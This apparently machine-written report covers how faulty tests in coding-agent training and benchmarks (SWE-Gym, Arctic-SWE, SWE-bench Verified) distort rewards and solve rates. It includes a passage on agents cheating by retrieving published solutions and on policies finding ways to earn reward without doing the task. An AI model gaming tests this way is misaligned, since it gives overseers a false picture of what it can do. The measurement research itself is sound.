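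Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the flawed tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. In moto-4846, they added the exact error message that the test expects, and the base model then solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none. Across the repaired tasks, the average number of successful attempts rose by about two in eight, while results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Some of the increase may come from hints in the repairs. The repair to dvc-4005, for instance, had to name a function, which also tells the agent where the fix belongs.

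Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks. The final collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, combines these 184 repaired tasks with the tasks that needed no repair, for a total of 1,087.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks misses the harmful errors

Zhang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set is a sample of SWE-Gym, including 77 tasks that the model had failed in all eight of its attempts before training.
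- The filtered set replaces those 77 tasks with others that the model sometimes solved.
- The audited set comes from SWE-Gym-Verified and closely matches the original set in difficulty.
- The hardened set is the audited set with extra tests against false passes.

Filtering out never-solved tasks is common practice, since a policy that always fails a task learns nothing from it. It might also seem a cheap way to remove unfair tests. In the original set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. But the sometimes-solved tasks do nearly all of the teaching:

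| Tasks in the original set whose tests reject correct fixes | Tasks | Groups in which rewards differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 21 |
| Sometimes solved | 85 | 461 |

The flawed tasks affect the policy through 461 groups, about a fifth of all the groups that affect it. The filter removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of those 461 groups.

The task pandas-53409 shows how the remaining errors happen. The task is to make pandas warn users who pass JSON text directly to `read_json`, because the developers plan to stop supporting this. The issue doesn't include the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test.

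The two passing attempts therefore had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six −0.25. If the test had accepted any clear warning and those four had also passed, six attempts would have had an advantage of +0.25 and the other two −0.75. The exact-wording check made the policy less likely to write four patches that may have been good, and rewarded it for guessing or remembering a sentence. The task came up several times in training. In the two runs with detailed records, 15 attempts failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once Zhang and colleagues removed the wording check.

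The model had solved pandas-53409 in two of its eight attempts before training, so a filter on solve rates keeps it. To see how common such cases are, Zhang and colleagues switched off the unfair checks in 20 tasks that the model sometimes solved and where they could remove the checks cleanly. About 30% of the attempts that had earned no reward then passed. More than half of the groups of attempts with differing rewards contained at least one of these newly passing attempts.

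An unfair test on a never-solved task can also mislead a policy, but this is rare. In moto-5137, the issue calls for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests require a second function to do so too. Thirty of 40 attempts failed only the test of the second function. The only attempt that earned a reward changed both functions, so training rewarded doing more than the issue called for.

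### What the audit gained

Each set went through three training runs with different random seeds. The table gives average solve rates on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, none of which come from the projects in SWE-Gym:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
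| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

The audited set beat the original one by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. On each benchmark, some original runs did better than some audited ones, but averaged over both, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. If the audit made no difference, this would happen by chance in one of 20 experiments, so the evidence is reasonably good but not conclusive.

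The evidence that filtering doesn't help is weaker. One of the three runs on the filtered set did very badly on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the gain from the filtered set would have been 2.3 points, more than the 1.4 from the original set but still less than the gain from the audited set.

The comparison may understate the audit's benefit. The original set was already better than raw SWE-Gym because Zhang and colleagues had excluded vague issues and limited never-solved tasks to 15%, down from 54% in the source pool. They also used the best saved version of each run. On the 100 tasks used to choose these versions, policies trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, the end of training, while those trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%.

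It is unclear which part of the audit produced the gain. The audited set has fewer misleading rewards, but the policy can also learn to solve its never-solved tasks. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with differing rewards, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Having more groups with differing rewards is not enough by itself, since the filtered set had the most. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so those repairs probably mattered less than the choice of tasks.

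### Extra tests against false passes

To make the hardened set, Zhang and colleagues turned their scripts into new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the gold patch and every patch not confirmed as a false pass. This rule protects correct patches, but it left many of the weakest tasks unchanged because, when every passing patch except the gold patch was wrong, there was no second correct patch to check that a new test was fair. The new tests caught about 25% of the false passes in a sample of patches from training.

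On the tasks with new tests, the policy earned about 13 points less reward, but training with those tests had hardly changed the policy. When Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the audited runs, which had trained without them, the rewards fell by about the same amount. In the two runs they could compare, training with the new tests made the policy only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them. This may be partly because training was short and each task came up only two or three times.

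Scores on the two benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. But a drop in false passes could not have shown up in these scores, because the benchmarks' own hidden tests also accept wrong patches. If two agents each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of the first agent's passes are wrong and only 5 of the second's are, both have a solve rate of 60% even though the second solved ten more tasks correctly.

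A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using stricter tests for the final grading. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One version's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 100 extra tests per task from EvalPlus.

The model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks than the model trained with the weak tests, when both were graded by the extra tests. The study's statistical bound puts the true gap below 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes they rewarded contained real bugs. But false passes did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the policy does not seem to have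 learned to exploit the weak tests. The same may be true of the SWE-Gym policies, although a small model writing single functions has far fewer ways to produce a subtly wrong patch.

### Two larger training efforts

Stronger tests appeared to help more in *Arctic-SWE* (Boyi Liu, Yite Wang and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month before the SWE-Gym study. The researchers started with 21,099 tasks from three other training collections and kept the 17,861 whose tests ran properly, failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch. For each remaining task, an agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the gold patch, then ran the training tests on them.

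A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 tasks (30%). One task, from the image library Pillow, requires the function `invert` to flip every pixel of a black-and-white image. The test calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. The tests rejected a correct patch on another 3,143 tasks (18%).

That 18% is far below the 55% for SWE-Gym, but the methods differ. The 18% excludes 1,233 tasks where Liu and colleagues could make a test fair by rewriting the issue, and including them raises the figure to about 24%. In one of their collections, a model wrote each issue from the tests, which leaves fewer unstated requirements. The SWE-Gym audit also used stronger models and examined each assertion separately.

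Liu and colleagues then strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the weakly tested tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The 3.6-point gap suggests that the stronger tests helped, but two runs with identical settings can differ by about two points, so a single run of each kind isn't enough to be sure.

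There are several plausible reasons why they saw a gain and Zhang and colleagues did not:

| | SWE-Gym study | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with strengthened tests | 143 of 512 | All 4,889 |
| What the new tests mostly check | Behaviour that already worked | The change that the issue requests |
| Length of training | 80 steps | At least 350 steps |
| Runs of each kind | 3 | 1 |

The second row may matter most. About 78% of the tests added in *Arctic-SWE* fail on the original code, which means they check the requested fix and can reject incomplete patches. A policy that learns to write complete patches should also pass more of a benchmark's ordinary hidden tests, but learning not to break untested behaviour does little to raise its score on them.

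A second comparison in *Arctic-SWE* tested the whole audit, using 7,500 tasks that passed it and a control group of the same size. Training on the accepted tasks led to better scores at every point measured. However, the audit had rejected about 91% of the control tasks, so the comparison was between mostly good and mostly bad tasks. Auditing an ordinary collection, which contains both, would probably bring a smaller gain.

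Good data also mattered less than a stable training system. Training on unaudited tasks from one collection raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. With the audited tasks it reached 65.0%, but on SWE-Bench Pro the audited tasks brought no improvement. Both sets led to 38.3% on the first version of that benchmark, and on the repaired version the audited tasks led to 59.7% and the unaudited ones to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues had also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which saved version of the model to report, which tends to inflate its score there.

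In the other study, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that makes the Qwen models had an agent judge whether each task's instruction was clear and whether its tests matched the instruction. Like the SWE-Gym audit, the study found that tasks that were never solved were more often faulty. Training on the remaining tasks improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The judge did not separate tests that are too strict from tests that are too weak, so the result can't show which error matters more.

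The paper argues more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, because a better policy finds new ways to get the reward without doing the task. Its main evidence on software tasks concerns cheating rather than honest but incorrect patches that pass. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a published solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for attempts overall, so training on test results would encourage agents to look for published solutions. After the Qwen team filtered the tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

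### How the SWE-Gym results compare with the theory

The theory of random errors predicts that a policy can learn from SWE-Gym. On the audited tasks, the base model passed about half of the time. If 26% of the patches that passed and all of those that failed were wrong, then about 21% of the wrong patches passed the tests. Counting the undetermined patches as wrong raises this to 39%. Since few false fails remain on these tasks, J is then roughly between 0.6 and 0.8. The policy did improve, but this is a weak test of the theory because J is so far above zero.

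Rad et al. and Egashira et al. both predict that a policy can't learn from tasks on which it never earns a reward. The SWE-Gym results fit this prediction closely. During training, the policy earned an average reward of 0.8% on never-solved tasks with unfair tests and 7.6% on never-solved tasks that passed the audit.

The prediction that consistent false fails only delay learning hasn't been tested on software tasks, and there is reason to doubt it. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy could avoid every false fail by changing one habit, such as a format. In SWE-Gym, one test requires a certain sentence and another requires a certain function name, so learning to satisfy one doesn't help with the next. Policies trained on the original tasks also got worse after step 30, which looks like more than a delay. But training was too short to show whether they would have recovered, and the original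 tasks differed from the audited ones in other ways.

False passes caused no detectable early plateau or collapse. On the tasks with extra tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the audited runs' passing patches at both the start and the end of training. The wrong patches may have had no common feature that the policy could learn, or 80 steps may have been too few to learn it. The extra tests also can't detect incomplete fixes, so they would have missed it if the policy had learned to fix only the case reported in the issue, a simple habit that weak tests often reward.

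Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that what a training system observes is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers it rewards, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced the rewarded errors and increased the share of correct answers. Applying this method to a coding agent would mean checking a sample of passing patches throughout training, with stricter tests or by hand.

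## What test errors do to a reported solve rate

A solve rate counts every wrong patch that passes as a success and every correct patch that fails as a failure. These errors push the score in opposite directions, so it can be too high, too low or, by luck, about right. Anyone who knows how common both errors are can correct the score:

correct rate = s(1 − q) + (1 − s)r

Suppose an agent passes the hidden tests on 60 of 100 tasks, for a reported solve rate of 60%. If 10% of its passing patches are wrong and 5% of its failing patches are correct, then 54 of the passing patches and 2 of the failing ones are correct, so the agent actually solved 56% of the tasks.

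### Correcting the top score on SWE-bench Verified

The agent TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code passed 394 of the 500 tasks, a solve rate of 78.8%. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 83 of those patches, so q is 21.1%. If all 83 were wrong and none of the 106 failing patches was correct, the agent solved 62.2% of the tasks correctly.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found about 82 flawed tasks. If TRAE wrote correct patches for all of them and every patch failed the tests, r would be 82/106, or 77%. That would add 16.4 points and bring the correct rate to 78.6%, almost exactly the original score.

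The 16.4 points are the most that those 82 tasks could add. The real addition is almost certainly much smaller, because agents pass some flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If TRAE passed as many, only 51 flawed tasks (10.2 points) would remain. Many of its patches for those 51 could also be wrong, since an unfair test rejects bad patches along with good ones. (The tests for the 362 unaudited tasks may also have rejected some correct patches.)

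METR's maintainers found a valid fix among the failing patches on only 3.7% of issues, though the true rate could be as high as 19%. The table applies both rates to TRAE. It also includes a lower value of q, the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for three older agents:

| | r = 0% | r = 3.7% | r = 19% | r = 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 11% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 74.2% | 86.5% |
| q = 21.1% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 66.2% | 78.6% |

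The original score is probably several points too high. For the errors to cancel out, r, the share of failing patches that are correct, would have to be 41% if q is 11%, and 78% if q is 21.1%. METR's maintainers also judged code quality, so r may be higher than they found, but 41% would be high. Even if the errors canceled out, a developer who merged every passing patch would still merge the incorrect ones.

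False passes matter more as scores rise, because more patches pass and could be wrong. At TRAE's solve rate, each percentage point of q lowers the correct rate by 0.79 points, while each point of r raises it by only 0.21. For SWE-agent, which solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench in 2024, the effects were 0.12 and 0.88 points. OpenAI therefore had good reason to concentrate on false fails when it built SWE-bench Verified. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, false fails can lower the score by at most 0.6 points. If 11% of its passing patches were wrong, its correct rate would be about 88%.

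The formula counts a correct fix as a success even if the model remembered or copied it.

### Absolute scores and rankings

Someone who wants to know how many issues an agent will fix needs both q and r. Someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better may need neither. If q and r are the same for both agents, the formula becomes

correct rate = r + (1 − q − r)s

If q and r add up to less than 1, the agent with the higher solve rate also has the higher correct rate, but the gap between the agents is smaller. With q at 20% and r at 10%, solve rates of 80% and 70% correspond to correct rates of 66% and 59%.

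The order can change if the error rates differ between agents. Among agents with solve rates near 78%, a three-point lead disappears if the leader's q is about three points higher. The full results by Yu and colleagues contain much larger differences than that:

| Agent | Solve rate | Passing patches that SWE-ABS rejects | Solve rate with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE (June 2025 version) | 75.2% | 22.9% | 58.0% |
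| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 14.4% | 64.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 15.5% | 65.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 23.5% | 56.8% |

TRAE was one task ahead of Sonar's agent on the original tests but 31 behind on the new ones. It fell from seventh place to 18th, while Sonar's agent rose from eighth to second. The last two agents in the table use the same model, so the software around a model seems to affect how many wrong patches pass the original tests. Some of these differences may not be real, because SWE-ABS probably rejects some correct patches that behave differently from the gold patch, which would penalise agents that write unusual fixes.

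False fails can also change how models rank. When the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that memorized or guessed the name will pass, and a model whose fix is equally good but uses another name will fail.

Many of the published ranks would mean little even if the tests made no errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results that the SWE-bench maintainers publish for each task in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The two leading agents on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other had not. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so the differences in their scores came from the other 164.

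They compared neighbours in the ranking with McNemar's test. It ignores the tasks on which two agents got the same result and asks whether the remaining tasks favour one agent by more than chance would explain. If b is the number of tasks that only the first agent solved and c the number that only the second solved, the difference is statistically significant when roughly

|b − c| > 1.96 √(b + c)

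Neighbours in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would need to lead the other by about 15 tasks, or three percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 pairs of neighbours had a significant difference.

This doesn't prove the agents are equally good, and agents further apart in the ranking often did differ significantly. Fengshuo Liu and colleagues recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their method puts the top 30 into three tiers, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons. They took the test results as given, though, and stricter tests might separate agents on some of the 285 tasks that all the top ten passed.

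A solve rate also depends on both the model and its agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks in nine different agents, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top 30 entries spanned only 8.8. The nine teams differed in effort and submission date, so the software may not explain the whole range. Still, a buyer can't assume that a model will keep its published score in another agent.

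### Progress over time

If q and r stay constant, a rising solve rate means real progress, though it somewhat exaggerates the gain in points. The solve rate is a less reliable measure of progress if the error rates change as models improve. Suppose a model with a solve rate of 40% and a q of 30% is replaced by one with a solve rate of 70% and a q of 22%. If no failing patch is correct, the correct rate rises from 28% to about 55%. The number of correct patches nearly doubles, while the solve rate rises by three quarters.

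It is unclear whether q is falling in this way. Yu and colleagues regraded patches from 29 models that had all run in the same agent, and the strengthened tests rejected a smaller share of the best models' passing patches than of most other models', which suggests that q is not falling. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than solve rates, which suggests that q is falling, but the maintainers in its study also rejected patches for their style.

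False fails distort measurements of progress most when scores are already high. If nobody could pass OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks without knowing unstated details, an agent without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement would have been on tasks that agents could pass only by remembering or guessing those details.

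### What developers report

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes launch announcements made after OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a SWE-Bench Pro score and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version.

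These warnings are useful, but they concern memorisation. None of the caveats Ganhotra quotes covers tests that accept wrong patches or includes an error rate to put into the formula.

Developers also report results on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but did not disclose how it chose or checked the tasks. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its previous model on an internal coding evaluation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, led its announcement of its Composer 2.5 model with results on its own CursorBench. A private benchmark makes memorisation less likely, but nobody outside the company can estimate q or r for it.

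Reporting had not clearly improved by September, when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models in the same week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the agent software, prompts and tools behind them. Marie did not think the published benchmarks could settle which model was best for coding agents, though they ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

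Even the number of tasks can vary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not run reliably on the developers' systems. Anthropic tested later releases on all 500. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score from about 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves, and that range is wider than many of the gaps between leading models.

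Outsiders can check a score if the developer describes the setup. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using OpenAI's own agent, Codex, and documented the hardware it used. The matching results confirm that the patches pass the tests as often as OpenAI reported, but not that the patches are correct.

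### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra, a co-author of the study by Ahmed and colleagues on agents that overfit their own tests, proposes a rule for all such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". His article is due to appear in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, and imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team because a sales presentation promised "70% on SWE-bench Verified". He wants every published score to come with:

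- the results of a manual review of the benchmark, including which tasks the reviewers removed
- the names and other interface details that the tests require but the tasks don't state
- the steps taken to keep solutions out of the models' training data, and the results of any checks
- a statement of the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

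He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

The second score could differ noticeably from the first. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faulty tasks in 168 benchmarks. Excluding the tasks it flagged raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking. But outsiders can calculate such a score only if they know which tasks are faulty, and Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the conclusions of its two audits without its verdict on each task.

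His list addresses false fails and memorisation better than false passes. None of its items specifically calls for an estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. Because q differs between agents, producing that estimate would require reviewing each agent's patches, not just auditing the benchmark once.

Estimating q to within five points either way for an agent with 394 passing patches, about 20% of them wrong, means reviewing about 150 patches. At half an hour each, that would take 75 hours for every new agent. Auditors also disagree. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports that two of its authors separately made 117 judgements about the setups on one leaderboard and agreed on 90 (76.9%) before discussing the rest.

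Strengthened tests are cheaper because they can be reused for every later agent. SWE-ABS cost $4.98 per strengthened task, or about $1,250 for all 251, not counting the time spent inspecting the tests. Checking the agents' behaviour needn't take much work either. *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with simulated users, uses an audit agent to look for problems such as hidden tests that leaked to the agent being tested. Keeping the audit's 13-item checklist up to date takes about one person-day per batch of runs.

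Publishing the details that hidden tests require also reveals answers, and future models may train on them. A developer could avoid this by keeping the tasks private and publishing the error rates and the number of faulty tasks, but readers would then have to trust whoever did the audit.

### The case for keeping test-based scores

Test-based scores are still good for detecting large differences. The 29 models that ran in the same agent had scores that were far apart, and the SWE-ABS tests hardly changed their order. Fengshuo Liu and colleagues found significant differences within 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring agents on the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and much larger gaps between agents' scores. Test errors would have to be very uneven to reverse a lead of 20 or 30 points.

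The alternatives to tests also make mistakes. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, and the untrained models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment recognised correct code hardly better than chance. Tests apply the same standard to every agent, and they are easy to rerun, whereas a maintainer's verdict on an old patch is harder to update. Because the SWE-bench leaderboard keeps the agents' patches, Yu and colleagues could regrade 11,041 of them without running any agent again.

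METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about what AI can do in practice, and does not advise against using them to compare models. Researchers seem to use them in much this way. All eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were sceptical of leaderboards but still used them as rough guides.

A company choosing between two models with similar scores would do better to try both on its own code, in the agent it plans to use. It would need a fairly large set of tasks. Fengshuo Liu and colleagues calculate that a test with 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more if the analysis treats the two models' results as independent samples. Comparing the models task by task can detect smaller differences, but how much smaller depends on how often their results differ.
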